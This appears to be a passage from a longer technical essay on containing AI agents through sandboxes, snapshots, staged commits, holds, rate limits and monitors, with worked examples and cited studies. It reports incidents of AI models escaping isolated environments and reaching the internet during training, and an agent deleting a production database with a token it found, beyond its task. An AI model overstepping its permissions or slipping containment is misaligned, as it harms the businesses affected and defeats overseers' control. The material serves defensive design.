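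A container gives a group of programs its own view of files, processes and network connections. But containers share the host's kernel, the core of the operating system, so a flaw in the kernel can expose the host and all the other containers. A virtual machine is a simulated computer with its own kernel, which puts another barrier between the agent and the host, but it uses more memory and starts more slowly than a container.

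A sandbox does not protect outside systems that the agent is allowed to use. OpenAI's *How we build safety, security, and privacy into dots* (2026) describes always-on agents that each have their own computer and work across the apps the user connects. The separate computer keeps an agent's mistakes from affecting the user's laptop, but it does not protect a connected mailbox. OpenAI adds a separate check before the agents act.

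### Fewer prompts, more configuration

Sandboxing can spare users many interruptions. In October 2025, Anthropic reported that sandboxing had cut permission prompts by 84% in its own use of Claude Code. In a snapshot of Codex by Trębacz and colleagues, only 720 of 10,000 actions needed to leave the sandbox. Users may also read the remaining prompts more carefully, though neither figure measures that.

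Anthropic describes sandboxing as high-maintenance, because each new capability needs configuring and anything that requires the network or the host machine breaks the isolation. A project that downloads a library needs an allowlist entry. If its tests start a database, the sandbox has to permit that too. When the team adds a payment provider, someone must create a test account and credential for it.

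A completely closed sandbox would leave most long tasks unfinished. If 7.2% of actions need to leave it, as in the Codex snapshot, and each action is independent of the others, the chance that a task of 50 actions never needs to leave is:

0.928⁵⁰ ≈ 2%

The true share is probably higher, because such actions cluster in certain tasks. Even an occasional need for one can stop work, and the agent may mistake a blocked download for an outage and waste an hour trying to repair a network that is working as the developer intended.

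### Trying a whole task on a copy

Staging avoids some of this cost, because the agent can have wide powers over a copy. The idea comes from databases, where a transaction is a group of changes that takes effect entirely or not at all. *Agentic Transaction* (2026) extends the term to agents. It treats a task as a sequence of steps ⟨*r*₁, …, *r*ₙ⟩, where each step is:

*r*ᵢ = (*c*ᵢ, *a*ᵢ, *f*ᵢ)

Here *c*ᵢ is the model's context at step *i*, *a*ᵢ is its action and *f*ᵢ is the feedback from the environment. The transaction commits only if it meets the task's conditions and preserves every invariant (a statement that must stay true, such as "every order belongs to a customer"). Otherwise, the system rolls back the intermediate effects or compensates for them.

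Judging the whole task at the end can reveal harm that no single call shows. An agent might copy customers' addresses into a file and later attach that file to an email to a supplier. Each call can look fine alone, but together they disclose the addresses to the supplier. *Cordon* (2026) makes it possible to connect the two calls by recording where each result came from and grouping staged local changes, pending outside effects and the authority the agent acted under into one unit. The system then commits or rolls back the whole unit.

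Coding agents already do a modest version of this with Git, the version-control system most programmers use. Anthropic recommends one of Claude Code's modes to developers who would rather review edits afterwards, in a list of changed lines, than approve them one by one. This works well for source code, but the list omits files that the project tells Git to ignore, and it can't show what a command did to a database.

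### A database migration in stages

Anthropic's incident log also includes an overeager agent that attempted migrations on a production database, the live one a business depends on. A migration changes how a database stores its records. With a staging database, a separate copy used for testing, the agent could have tried the migrations without touching the live one.

Suppose the espresso shop stores order totals as text, such as "900.00", and the owner asks an agent to convert them to whole cents. The database holds 40,000 orders, which add up to $3,240,000. Software first copies the database to a separate server. The agent's sandbox can reach only that server, and the agent's password works nowhere else.

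The agent writes a script that adds a column for cents and fills it from the text. After the script runs on the copy, a program checks whether the copy still contains 40,000 orders, whether every order has an amount, and whether the amounts add up to the same total as before. The first two checks pass, but the total is only $3,000,200. In 200 orders of $1,200 each, the amount was written as "1,200.00", and the script stopped at the comma and recorded $1. The system discards the copy. The agent corrects the script and runs it on a fresh copy, and all three checks pass.

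Meanwhile, the shop has taken 35 new orders, which would be lost if the system replaced the live database with the copy. The system should instead run the tested script on the live database, inside a transaction, and repeat the checks with an up-to-date total. If a check fails, the database undoes all the script's changes. Of two widely used databases, PostgreSQL supports this for most changes to a table's structure, while MySQL makes most such changes permanent immediately, so recovering from a failure halfway through requires a repair or a backup.

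The commit has to apply the script that passed, and the agent should play no part in this last step. If the agent redid the migration on the live database, it might run something that nobody had inspected.

A successful test can still miss problems. No customers use the copy, so nobody will notice if the script locks the orders table for three minutes, which would stop people from checking out in the live shop. Another program may still expect the old column, so that column is worth keeping for a while. The migration is easiest to undo before the commit, because once the shop has taken orders under the new system, restoring the earlier snapshot would erase them.

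### The price of a snapshot

Rollback requires a snapshot, a saved state that the system can return to. *Fault-Tolerant Sandboxing for AI Coding Agents* (2025) tested a sandbox that treats an agent's operations as file-system transactions. The sandbox rolled back every failed state in the tests, with an overhead of 14.5%, or about 1.8 seconds per operation. Those figures imply that an operation took about 12 seconds without the overhead. If the delay is the same for quick commands, a one-second command would take about 2.8 seconds.

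The paper compares this 1.8-second delay to the price of error-correcting memory in servers, and argues that the cost of recovering a ruined production database is "essentially infinite" by comparison. That is an overstatement if the database has good backups. If a mistake wastes two hours of work (7,200 seconds) that a snapshot would have saved, snapshots save time overall only if such mistakes happen more than once in 4,000 operations.

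Later systems make snapshots considerably more practical. *Planarian* (2026) takes a snapshot of the sandbox after every tool call. The researchers recorded an agent's tool calls and replayed them with different snapshot methods. The table shows how much longer the tasks took with each method than without snapshots.

| Tasks | Planarian | Full snapshots |
|---|---|---|
| Nine system-administration tasks | 1% | 20% |
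| Sixteen build and configuration tasks | Less than 3% | 59% |

Much depends on whether the snapshot finishes while the model is still working out its next call. If the snapshot takes *s* seconds, the model takes *t*, and the two run at the same time, the extra wait is:

max(0, *s* − *t*)

On the build and configuration tasks, full snapshots and rollbacks took about 24 times as long as Planarian's, so they were much harder to fit within the time already spent waiting for the model. Most of the system-administration tasks changed few files, which kept the overhead of copying low. It might be higher for an agent that rewrites large files at every step.

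A snapshot also has to capture the right parts of a sandbox's state. *DeltaBox* (2026) divides that state into files and the memory of running programs, and compares methods that save one or the other.

| Method | Time to save | Time to restore | Restores files | Restores running programs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| File-system snapshot (Btrfs or LVM) | 10–100 ms | 10 ms–1 s | Yes | No |
| Virtual-machine snapshot (Firecracker) | 200 ms–2 s | 120–700 ms | No | Yes |

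Suppose an agent edits a settings file, starts a web server that reads it, and then asks for a rollback. If the system restores only the file, the server keeps running with the edited settings. The next test may pass or fail because of settings that are no longer in any file, and the agent will look for the fault in the wrong place.

### Emails, payments and cloud servers

None of these methods can take back an email once the agent has sent it. *Fault-Tolerant Sandboxing for AI Coding Agents* acknowledges that a file-system snapshot can't "un-send" a request to an outside service, so the perfect rollback rate it reports applies only to what the snapshot covers. Even fetching a web page has an outside effect, since the site's owner learns which page somebody requested.

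The system can hold some of these effects until the commit. An email can wait as a draft, and *Cordon* tracks pending effects for this purpose. Some services also have their own staging step. With many card payments, a shop can reserve the money first and collect it later, and Terraform, a tool for setting up cloud services, can list its planned changes before making them.

As with edit automata, holding an effect works only if the rest of the task doesn't need its result. Holding a payment, for example, fails if the agent needs the payment's reference number for a letter to the customer.

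The system can also let an outside effect happen and compensate for it later. If an agent starts a cloud server and then fails a check, *Fault-Tolerant Sandboxing for AI Coding Agents* proposes that the rollback should also tell the cloud provider to shut the server down. This requires someone to write a call that reverses each outside call the sandbox permits, on top of the configuration that each new capability already needs.

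| Effect | Before the commit | After the commit | What remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edit to a local file | Make it on a copy | Restore the earlier version | Usually nothing |
| New cloud server | List the planned change | Shut the server down | Its cost so far, and anything it sent |
| Card payment | Reserve the money | Refund it | Possible fees, and a confused customer |
| Email | Keep it as a draft | Send a correction | The recipient has read it |

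Compensation can also fail. If the connection drops before the cloud provider returns the new server's name, the system may not know what to shut down. The commit can also stop halfway. If the payment goes through but the email service is down, the customer receives the money without an explanation, and no database can cancel the payment and the email together. It therefore helps to put irreversible steps last, after every check has passed.

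Only 0.8% of the tool calls in Anthropic's sample appeared irreversible, so few actions may need this care. But irreversible actions are the ones useful to an agent that intends harm, which can do all its damage by sending one message while leaving every file intact.

### When the reply is simulated

If an action can't run for real during a test, the sandbox can return an invented reply. A test payment system might answer every refund with "success", while the real one sometimes reports an expired card or accepts a refund that fails two days later. A staged run with the test system shows what the agent does when everything works, but not whether it would send the same refund twice after an unclear error.

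In *Agentic Transaction*, the agent chooses its next action after seeing the feedback *f*ᵢ. If that feedback is simulated, every later step depends on an event that never happened. Suppose each simulated reply independently has a 95% chance of matching the real one closely enough not to change the agent's behaviour. A run with ten such replies then has only about a 60% chance of matching throughout (0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.60).

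Simulated replies can also hide a mistake by accepting something a real system would reject. In Sah and colleagues' experiment, the simulated shop accepted an invented customer. A real shop would probably have found no match in its records, and the agent would have had to ask.

A sandbox can replay recorded replies from the real service, including its errors, but recordings only cover requests that someone has made before. Another option is to run the task in the sandbox only up to its first outside effect, perform that effect for real once the checks have passed, and take a new snapshot. Less of the test then depends on guesses, but the task's effects are committed in stages rather than all at once. An agent may also behave differently if it recognises that it is in a simulation.

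### OpenAI's pause in September 2026

Companies that train AI models face the same questions on a much larger scale, because models in training also write and run code. In July 2026, OpenAI models escaped an isolated environment during a security evaluation and gained access to systems belonging to Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. OpenAI concluded that isolated environments alone could not contain highly capable models, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026).

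OpenAI responded with stronger isolation and more monitoring, and its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes the effects on its research. The company stopped research jobs that could run code or use tools able to reach the internet, then examined them one by one before letting them resume. A significant number were still waiting in August. The work brought "great cost and delays to frontier research", and monitoring alone used roughly 20% as much computing power as the model activity it covered.

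On September 20, an agent in a training run gained limited access to the internet, although the setup should have restricted it to a stored copy of the web. IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026) quotes OpenAI's explanation that its safety case had assumed that the model couldn't reach the live internet and that monitoring would detect any attempt that succeeded. The first assumption was false, but the monitoring did detect the access.

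The Japanese news report *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (日本時事新聞, 2026) gives the timing. The monitoring system detected the behaviour within 15 minutes, and a person began to investigate three minutes after that. Staff stopped the run two and a half hours later. OpenAI then paused training and evaluation of its most capable models, and other use of them with tools, until October 1. It would lift the pause only after a confirmed fix and further attempts to break the system.

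OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on November 18, says that frontier models now train without an internet connection. Campbell (2026) had reported the change in October in *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training*. 日本時事新聞 describes three layers of isolation. A sandbox restricts the model's permissions, a virtual machine separates the job from the underlying computer, and a boundary around the network and cloud cuts the whole cluster off from the internet. After the September incident, OpenAI also built the block on internet access as two independent layers, so a mistake in one shouldn't be enough to give a model access.

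OpenAI has groups of its strongest models continually try to reach the internet or cross the training environment's boundaries, so that staff can fix weaknesses before they are exploited. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* presents this testing as part of the conditions under which training resumed. Other systems monitor everything the frontier models produce. If a model does reach the internet, these systems alert security staff and automatically stop the job.

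A central system carries out such stops. According to OpenAI's *Control Room*, it halts a research job's output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene, and it also stops model output if the system itself fails. It acts where the models run, so it doesn't depend on whether each researcher's program has an off switch. The 35 seconds don't include the time people take to decide. In September, people were reviewing the alert for most of the time before the run stopped, and a faster switch doesn't shorten that review. The automatic stop might reduce the delay, since it no longer waits for people to decide.

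OpenAI relies this heavily on isolation only during research. Models at that stage haven't finished their safety training, they sometimes work in very large groups, and nobody reviews each action. The main protections change as a model moves towards ordinary use.

| Stage | Where the model works | Main protections |
|---|---|---|
| Research | In isolated environments | Isolation and monitoring |
| Use by staff | Outside isolation, on real work | Alignment, classifiers and monitoring |
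| Public release | With customers | Alignment, classifiers and later investigation |

Once a company's staff use a model for their own work, it can reach the internet and the company's Slack messages and source code. Cutting those connections would remove most of the reason for using it. OpenAI instead requires staff who use Codex to have an automatic reviewer check risky actions by default, and it monitors especially for confidential data leaving the company.

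## When does delaying an action reduce harm?

Delaying an action reduces harm only if something useful can happen in the interval. If a fraudulent $900 refund is held overnight and nobody looks at it, the shop loses the same $900 a day later. During the delay, a person might review the action, the owner might notice it and cancel it, or new evidence might arrive, such as a second claim for a broken espresso machine from the same customer. Sometimes it is enough for the delay to slow the spread of damage so that somebody can contain it.

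Suppose a monitor holds every action it flags. Let *s* be the share of held actions that are harmful, *q* the chance that somebody stops a harmful one before the hold ends, and *H* the harm it would do. Let *c* be the average cost of holding an action, including the harmless ones that reviewers cancel by mistake. Holding the actions is better than running them immediately if:

*sqH* > *c*

In the earlier invented example, a monitor flagged 9 harmful calls and about 100 harmless ones, so *s* is about 8%. If each harmful call is a fraudulent $900 refund and staff catch half of them, holding saves about $37 per held refund. That is probably more than a day's wait costs the shop. If staff catch none, a hold of any length saves nothing.

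Unlike blocking, a hold still lets the 100 good refunds through, a day late, but it also lets through whatever the staff miss.

### Four ways to delay

A fixed hold applies the same delay to every action of a certain kind. For example, all refunds above $500 might wait until the next morning. Staff and customers can plan around this rule, but it treats a customer of ten years the same as someone who opened an account an hour ago.

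The delay can also get longer as the agent's actions look more suspicious. A slightly odd action adds a second, while a long run of odd actions slows the agent almost to a stop. Most false alarms therefore cause only a short delay. This approach doesn't help if a single harmful action looks ordinary, because the monitor won't slow it down.

A rate limit caps how many actions can take effect in a given period and queues the rest. The monitor doesn't have to judge any single action. Rate limits are useful against harm that adds up over many actions, such as unwanted emails to thousands of customers, but not against harm that a single action can do.

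The system can also let an action take effect at once but keep it reversible for a set time, as when deleted files stay in a bin for 30 days. The agent's later steps then don't have to wait. Unlike a staged run, this changes the real system straight away, so any harm lasts until somebody reverses the action. If an agent deletes a shop's database, the website goes down immediately, even if the shop can restore the data later.

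### Slowing down programs that behave strangely

Computer security researchers tested delays long before there were AI agents. By 2000, commercial intrusion detectors could already kill programs and cut off connections, but administrators did not use these responses widely because the risk of locking out a legitimate user was too high. In *Automated Response Using System-Call Delays* (2000), Somayaji and Forrest looked for a response so mild that an occasional false alarm wouldn't matter.

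Their system, pH, ran inside the Linux operating system and watched system calls, the requests that programs make to the operating system to open a file or start another program, for example. For each program, pH learned which calls normally came before which others within a window of six. It then counted how many of the program's last 128 calls had been anomalous. If that count was *n*, and *n* was above zero, every further call had to wait:

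delay = *k* × 2ⁿ

The setting *k* was 0.04 seconds in the experiments, so one recent anomaly delayed each call by 0.08 seconds, four delayed it by 0.64 seconds, and ten would delay it by about 41 seconds.

Somayaji and Forrest tried three attacks that could each give an intruder full control of the computer. They compared delays with the simpler response of stopping a suspicious program from starting any other program.

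| Attack | Anomalous calls | Delays alone | Refusing to start other programs |
|---|---|---|---|
| A hidden password in a remote-login program | 5 | The intruder got in, but the connection was slow | Stopped the attack |
| A memory error in the same program | 4 | The intruder got in, but every command was slow | Stopped the attack |
| A flaw in Linux, exploited through a mail program | 47 in one process | Held the attack for at least two hours | No effect |

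Delays worked only against the attack that caused the most anomalies. In the other two cases, the intruder still had control over a slow connection, so the delay helps only if somebody notices in the meantime. Even a two-hour delay may not stop a patient attacker. Somayaji and Forrest suggested automatically killing any program that had been delayed for a long time, such as 30 minutes. This would turn the delay into a block, but somebody would have that time to object first.

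They also pointed out that a delay gives the computer time for a more thorough analysis. Similarly, if a fast, lightweight monitor flags an agent's call as suspicious, the call could wait a few seconds while a slower model reads the whole session. This doesn't interrupt anyone, and if the call is harmless, the agent loses very little time.

The researchers installed pH on their own computers to see how it affected everyday use. Monitoring alone made a large software build only about 4% slower. The delays caused more trouble. Small programs such as a desktop clock slowed down when the user moved windows, and a delay to the program that controlled the display could freeze the user's whole session.

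pH never delayed web browsers or text editors, because their behaviour varied too much for it to settle on a normal profile. An agent that does different work every day would probably pose the same problem. A monitor that looks only for unusual behaviour would either flag such an agent constantly or learn to accept almost anything.

### Limiting how fast harm spreads

In 2002, Matthew Williamson of Hewlett-Packard proposed a rate limit to slow computer worms, which are programs that copy themselves from machine to machine. Antivirus software recognised worms by their code, but people first had to analyse each new worm, and some worms spread too fast for them to do so in time. One called Slammer had a significant presence around the world in less than an hour (Ször and Perriot, 2003, *Slamdunk*). A patch had been available for six months, but many companies hadn't installed it.

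Williamson's limit relied on the fact that an ordinary computer mostly contacts the same few machines, while a fast worm tries to reach hundreds of new ones every second. Twycross and Williamson describe a working version in *Implementing and testing a virus throttle*. Connections to the five most recent destinations go through immediately. All others join a queue, and the throttle releases connections to one new destination per second. If the queue reaches 100, the throttle blocks all further connection attempts.

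If a worm tries *r* new machines per second, the queue grows by *r* − 1 per second, so it should fill after about:

100 / (*r* − 1) seconds

For a test worm that tried 20 machines per second, the formula gives a stopping time of 5.3 seconds, and the measured time was 5.4 seconds. The throttle stopped a real worm, Nimda, in a quarter of a second, after one connection. Williamson and colleagues report in *Virus Throttling*, an article in the same magazine issue as *Slamdunk*, that a slower test worm, which tried two machines per second, ran for 106 seconds and made 104 connections. If a worm tries one new machine per second or fewer, the queue never fills and the throttle has no effect.

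Twycross and Williamson also released Nimda on a network of 16 vulnerable machines. Without throttles, the worm infected all 16 in just over 20 minutes on average. With throttles on three quarters of the machines, it infected only about half of them in that time and hadn't reached them all after 70 minutes. With throttles on every machine, it couldn't spread. Throttles on half the machines or fewer made little difference. A throttle stops an infected machine from passing the worm on but doesn't protect that machine from infection, so most of the benefit depends on many machines having throttles.

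The throttle delays connections instead of dropping them because some are legitimate. Williamson and colleagues report that the recommended settings for web traffic delay at most about three in a thousand ordinary connections, by one second each. Few users would notice delays this short. Williamson later described throttling as a way to slow and contain a virus until slower but more definite measures are ready.

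A similar limit could apply to an agent that sends email. For email, Williamson and colleagues suggested a limit of about one new address every ten minutes. Suppose an agent mistakenly starts emailing all 3,000 of a shop's customers at ten in the evening. By eight the next morning it has reached about 60 of them, and staff can cancel the remaining messages. But a newsletter the shop wants to send would take about three weeks, so somebody would have to lift the limit for it. A rate limit works well only if useful work is much slower than harmful work, which often isn't the case with agents, since speed is part of what makes them useful.

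### Holding a suspicious bank payment

Banks now delay some payments to counter fraud in which a criminal persuades somebody to send money. The payment looks genuine to the bank because the real customer made it. Banks in the UK must normally deliver a payment by the end of the next business day. Since 30 October 2024, HM Treasury's *The Payment Services (Amendment) Regulations 2024* (2024) have allowed them to hold certain payments until the end of the fourth business day after they receive the order.

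The bank must establish reasonable grounds to suspect fraud by someone other than the payer by the end of the next business day. It may use the extra time only to contact the payer or another relevant party and decide whether to make the payment, and it may delay the payment only as long as that takes. It must normally tell the payer about the delay, the reasons for it and what the payer needs to do.

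The rule therefore ties each hold to a particular source of new evidence. The Financial Conduct Authority's *Guidance for firms that enables a risk-based approach to payments* (2024) adds that an unusual payment isn't necessarily suspicious. Firms told the regulator that they also needed the delay to talk victims out of paying. If a bank simply refuses the payment, a customer who trusts the fraudster may send the money through another provider.

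An agent that has followed an attacker's injected instructions is in a similar position to the deceived customer. It may have a convincing reason for the payment, so asking it to confirm achieves little. Asking the user is more useful, because the user knows whether the supplier's bank details have changed.

Holding a legitimate payment can cause harm. According to the FCA, firms worried that a merchant who hasn't received the money will assume the customer has cancelled and keep the goods, although the payment may still arrive days later. The bank has to cover any interest and charges that the delay causes the payer, whether or not it eventually makes the payment, but not wider losses such as a missed investment. This liability gives banks a reason to hold payments sparingly. Developers who add a waiting period to an agent usually have less reason to be careful, since users bear the harm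 from delays.

Before the change, the government estimated that 2.7 million to 16.4 million payments, or 0.04% to 0.24% of the total, would raise a possible fraud alert. Its earlier estimate of 16 to 27 million was the result of a spreadsheet error. In its review, *The Payment Services (Amendment) Regulations 2024* (2024), the government's Regulatory Policy Committee accepted the corrected costing but rated the plan for monitoring and evaluating the policy as weak. The forecast net benefit was £87.7 million.

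It isn't clear how much fraud the holds have prevented. Frontier Economics' *Independent Evaluation of APP Scam Policies* (2026) found that the monthly value of these scams was about 21% lower in the year after October 2024 than in 2023. But banks also had to start reimbursing most victims in October 2024, and the evaluation attributes the fall at least partly to that. The rule on delayed payments was outside the evaluation's scope.

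### A database deleted in nine seconds

A waiting period can fail to prevent harm when it covers only some of the ways to take an action, as an incident in April 2026 showed. A coding agent running on Claude Opus 4.6 in the programming tool Cursor deleted the live database of PocketOS, whose software car rental businesses depend on. AI Incident Database's *Railway API* dates the deletion to 24 April. The outage lasted 30 hours, according to OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026), an incident record with an AI-generated summary.

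Railway, the cloud provider that hosted the database, describes the incident in Abdelwahab's *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*. Nobody had told the agent to delete a database. It was trying to fix an unrelated problem and decided that deletion was a reasonable step. It found an access token on the user's computer that gave it control of the whole Railway account, and sent a single deletion request.

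If a person had deleted the database through Railway's website, the company would have kept the data for 48 hours. But the agent used the API, the interface for programs, where deletion was immediate. The request also made the backups look unavailable. Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data* (2026) reports that PocketOS's founder at first thought the data was lost, but Railway recovered it.

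Within days, Railway extended the 48-hour period to deletions through the API and also delayed the deletion of backups. Railway's *Changelog #0288* (2026) attributes the change to the incident and points out that a person hesitates before a bad command while an agent "calls the next tool".

This waiting period is part of the hosting service, so it applies whichever tool the agent uses. A monitor around the agent would have had to recognise the deletion inside a general-purpose command for sending web requests. The waiting period also works regardless of the agent's intentions, as long as the agent can't shorten it.

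Abdelwahab, in *How We Oops-Proofed Infrastructure Deletion on Railway*, explains how the delay works for deletions through the website:

1. The software checks that the user is an administrator, and asks for a second proof of identity if the account has one set up.
2. It marks the data with a deletion time 48 hours away.
3. It emails the administrators.
4. It waits for somebody to cancel or for the 48 hours to run out.
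5. If somebody cancels, it restores the data. Otherwise it destroys the data permanently.

If the process hits an error while the deletion is pending, the software clears the deletion time and reports the failure, so an error tends to preserve the data. But if nobody responds, the deletion goes ahead, so the 48-hour delay helps only if an administrator reads the email in time. If a deletion is requested at 6 p.m. on a Friday, the delay ends at 6 p.m. on Sunday, before anyone is back at work.

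PocketOS noticed the deletion without an email because its service had stopped working. If an agent deleted an archive of old invoices, people might not notice until the accountant asked for it in March. Rarely used data therefore needs a longer delay before deletion becomes permanent, which usually requires only some extra storage.

### How much does a reviewer catch?

Most delays rely on a person to review the action and stop it if it's harmful. In the inequality above, *q* measures how often this works, and recent evidence suggests that *q* can be very low.

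In August 2026, Anthropic published an experiment with 1,053 paid professional testers who used Claude Code in a test environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not for what. Partway through each session, the software replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Approving the command had no real effect.

143 testers (13.6%) refused the command, while the classifier behind Claude Code's automatic approval mode blocked 937 of the same commands (89%). Testers stopped about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed the same.

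The classifier also caught nearly everything that the testers caught. It blocked 800 commands that the testers approved, while the testers stopped only 6 that the classifier allowed. If both had reviewed every command and either could stop it, they would have caught 943 (89.6%), compared with 937 (89.0%) for the classifier alone. On this evidence, asking a tired user to check everything that a good classifier has already passed adds almost nothing.

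Anthropic was testing its own product and used the results to justify making automatic approval the default. The setting was also artificial, because the testers weren't working on their own projects and a mistake wouldn't have harmed them. A developer who sees a command to delete their own company's database might well be more careful. However, real users approve 97% of permission prompts. Most of those prompts are probably harmless, but users could have carefully refused at most 3% of them.

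Anthropic also had a model grade real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Among those with manual approval, 6.3% contained serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those in automatic mode. The setting wasn't artificial, but users chose their own mode, and those who choose manual approval may do riskier work.

People may still be useful reviewers. The testers had to find one dangerous command among many routine ones while doing other work, and a hold can give a reviewer fewer cases and more time. Users do seem to respond differently to different kinds of question. They reject 39% of the plans that Claude presents for approval but only 3% of permission prompts. Some of those plans are presumably just bad, so the gap doesn't measure attention to safety. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems.

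More time doesn't help much if the reviewer can't tell what the action will do. A request to delete "volume 3d2c" gives them little reason to worry. Even a ten-second review would probably work much better if the reviewer were told that the action would delete the live database, with all of this year's bookings, and that the user had asked only for a fix to the test site.

The hold also has to last longer than people take to react. When a model gained internet access during training in September 2026, OpenAI's staff stopped the run about two and a half hours after somebody began to investigate, so a one-hour hold would have ended before they acted.

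### What waiting costs

Some actions lose value if they are late. If a supplier charges a fee for invoices paid after Friday, and a monitor holds a shop's legitimate payment from Friday afternoon until Monday, the shop has to pay the fee. If an agent tries to renew a website's security certificate an hour before it expires, holding the call overnight lets the certificate expire. The monitor therefore needs access to deadlines, and urgent calls should move to the front of the review queue. They should still be reviewed, because fraudsters often claim that a payment is urgent.

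Other actions become wrong while they wait. Suppose the $900 refund is held overnight, and that evening the customer phones the shop and an employee refunds the money by hand. If the held refund then goes through, the customer gets $1,800. Before releasing an action, the software should check that the facts behind it are still true, and return the action to the agent if they aren't.

A hold can also block later steps that depend on the held action. If a task has five steps that are each held overnight, and each needs the result of the one before, the task takes at least five nights. The agent can save time by doing unrelated work while it waits or by submitting independent steps together so that they are all held on the same night. Where a service offers recoverable deletion, the agent can continue immediately, so for actions that can be undone, this option causes much less delay than a hold.

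The most serious problem with delaying actions arises when held actions arrive faster than people can review them. Suppose the agents in the invented example make their 10,000 calls every working day, so the monitor holds 109 calls a day, 9 of them harmful. One employee can spend six hours a day reviewing them and needs five minutes for each, which is enough time for 72 calls. The queue therefore grows by 37 calls a day. After ten days, 370 calls are waiting, and the employee would need more than five days to clear them even if no new ones arrived.

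A time limit on the hold only changes how the system fails. Suppose each call waits for at most two working days, and the employee always reviews the oldest call first. From about the fourth day, 37 calls a day reach the limit before anyone has read them. If the system then runs them, about three harmful calls a day take effect without review. If it refuses them, the agents lose about 34 harmless calls a day, and somebody has to deal with the unfinished work.

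The shop could hire a second reviewer, or the employee could spend three minutes on each call instead of five, which would raise the daily capacity to 120 calls. But hurried reviews probably catch fewer harmful calls. Halving the monitor's false-positive rate from 1% to 0.5% would be better, because it would cut the queue to 59 calls a day without removing any of the harmful ones. One person could read them all with an hour to spare.

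Williamson's throttle shuts off the connection when the queue gets long, because a long queue suggests infection. A shop could similarly pause its agents when too many calls are waiting, which would stop the backlog from growing. In this example, though, more than nine in ten of the waiting calls are false alarms, so the pause would mostly interrupt harmless work. Even when the queue is short, the reviewer can miss harmful calls. If the employee read all nine harmful calls a day but spotted them no more often than Anthropic's testers did, about eight would still go through.

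## What does the agent learn from being corrected?

When a monitor changes, refuses or holds an action, the agent can learn from it in two ways. During the task, the agent reads whatever the software returns and uses that to choose its next call. What it reads usually stops mattering when the session ends, unless the agent keeps notes. Later, if developers train the model on records of the agent's work, training can make some behaviour more common in every future session.

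### What the agent reads

The table shows what a customer-service agent might read after it proposes a $900 refund under a $500 limit.

| Response | What the agent reads | What it learns about the monitor |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal with a reason | "Refunds above $500 need a supervisor" | The rule and the exact limit |
| Refusal without a reason | "Not run" | Something about this call was unacceptable |
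| Disclosed edit | "Refunded $500 of the $900 requested" | The limit, or a good guess at it |
| Silent edit | "Success" | Nothing, until it looks up the payment |
| Silent redraw | Its second proposal and the result | Nothing |
| Pause | "Pending", or a late reply | This kind of call may attract a check |

A silent redraw reveals the least because the software removes the rejected proposal from the agent's history. But this also prevents the agent from correcting its mistake. If it has misread the refund policy, it will propose $900 for the next customer too, and the monitor will have to catch the error again.

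An unexplained pause can mislead the agent. If a refund call returns nothing for an hour, the agent may assume the payment system has failed and send the refund again. A reply such as "pending review until tomorrow" prevents this, but the agent also learns from it that somebody will look at the refund.

In Claude Code, the developer decides much of what the agent reads. According to Anthropic's reference page for hooks, a hook can change a call and also add a note about the change to the model's context. Some other notices reach the user but not the model. Anthropic advises developers to write the notes as statements of fact, because text that looks like an outside command can trigger Claude's defences against prompt injection, and the agent then shows the text to the user instead of relying on it. Notes can also go out of date. If a user resumes an old session, Claude Code replays the notes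 saved from the middle of that session, so an agent could keep following a $500 limit that the shop has since raised.

### The customer who was promised $900

Suppose the monitor silently cuts the refund from $900 to $500 and the payment tool returns only "success". The agent believes it has refunded the full amount, so it writes to the customer that $900 is on its way and closes the case. Two days later, the customer sees only $500 and complains. The agent looks up the payment, concludes that something went wrong with the first refund, and sends the missing $400. The customer has now received $900, although the agent never meant to exceed the limit. A cap on the running total would stop the second payment, but it wouldn't prevent the false promise.

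If the payment tool returns a receipt for $500, the agent may notice the difference immediately. It then has to guess whether the cause is a limit, a bug or its own mistake. To keep the edit hidden, the software would have to change the receipt as well. Claude Code's hooks let developers rewrite a tool's results as well as its inputs, which is useful for removing a password from a result. But if the shop's software changed "$500" to "$900" on a receipt, it would deceive the agent and, through the agent, the customer.

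One good reason to tell the agent what actually happened to its action is that it plans later steps from its record of earlier ones, so one false entry can spoil work that the monitor never touched. Another is that an agent that discovers tool results are sometimes false has less reason to believe the true ones.

Anthropic takes a similar approach to suspicious content in Claude Code's automatic approval mode. When a file or web page appears to contain injected instructions, a scanner adds a warning, before the agent reads the content, to treat it as suspect and go by what the user asked for. If one agent delegates work to another and a check of the second agent's actions finds a problem, the first agent still receives the results, with a security warning at the top. An agent can learn from these warnings that a check exists, but a well-meaning agent can also use them to act sensibly.

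Not telling a hostile agent about the clamp has one small advantage. If the agent believes it has sent $900 to an accomplice, it has no reason to try again until it looks up the payment or hears from the accomplice. But the shop still loses $500, which a refusal would have saved, so secrecy is a weak argument for a silent clamp.

The software can also tell the agent what happened without explaining why. For example, "not run" is accurate and reveals little. Hiding the limit is harder with clamping, because the clamped value is the limit, and an accurate report of the payment includes that value.

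### Who benefits from a reason?

Sankar and colleagues measured how much a reason helps a refused agent, using LEANGUARD, the monitor that checks calls against a formally written policy. In one arrangement, the agent learned only that its call had not run. In the other, it also received the rule it had broken and a hint, such as to ask the customer to confirm an exchange. Five Qwen models attempted 278 customer-service tasks in each arrangement.

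| Result across the five models | Refusal only | Refusal with rule and hint |
|---|---|---|
| Blocked calls | 983 | 719 |
| Different actions refused | 620 | 526 |
| Refused actions that later ran properly | 34 (5.5%) | 48 (9.1%) |
| Tasks completed | 68.9% | 70.9% |

When refusals came with reasons, the agents repeated themselves less and met the missing requirement more often. They also completed more tasks, but that increase could be due to chance. The largest model completed fewer tasks with reasons than without. It solved 43 tasks only without reasons, but Sankar and colleagues found that in 35 of these, the agent with reasons had never been refused anything, so the reasons can't explain those failures.

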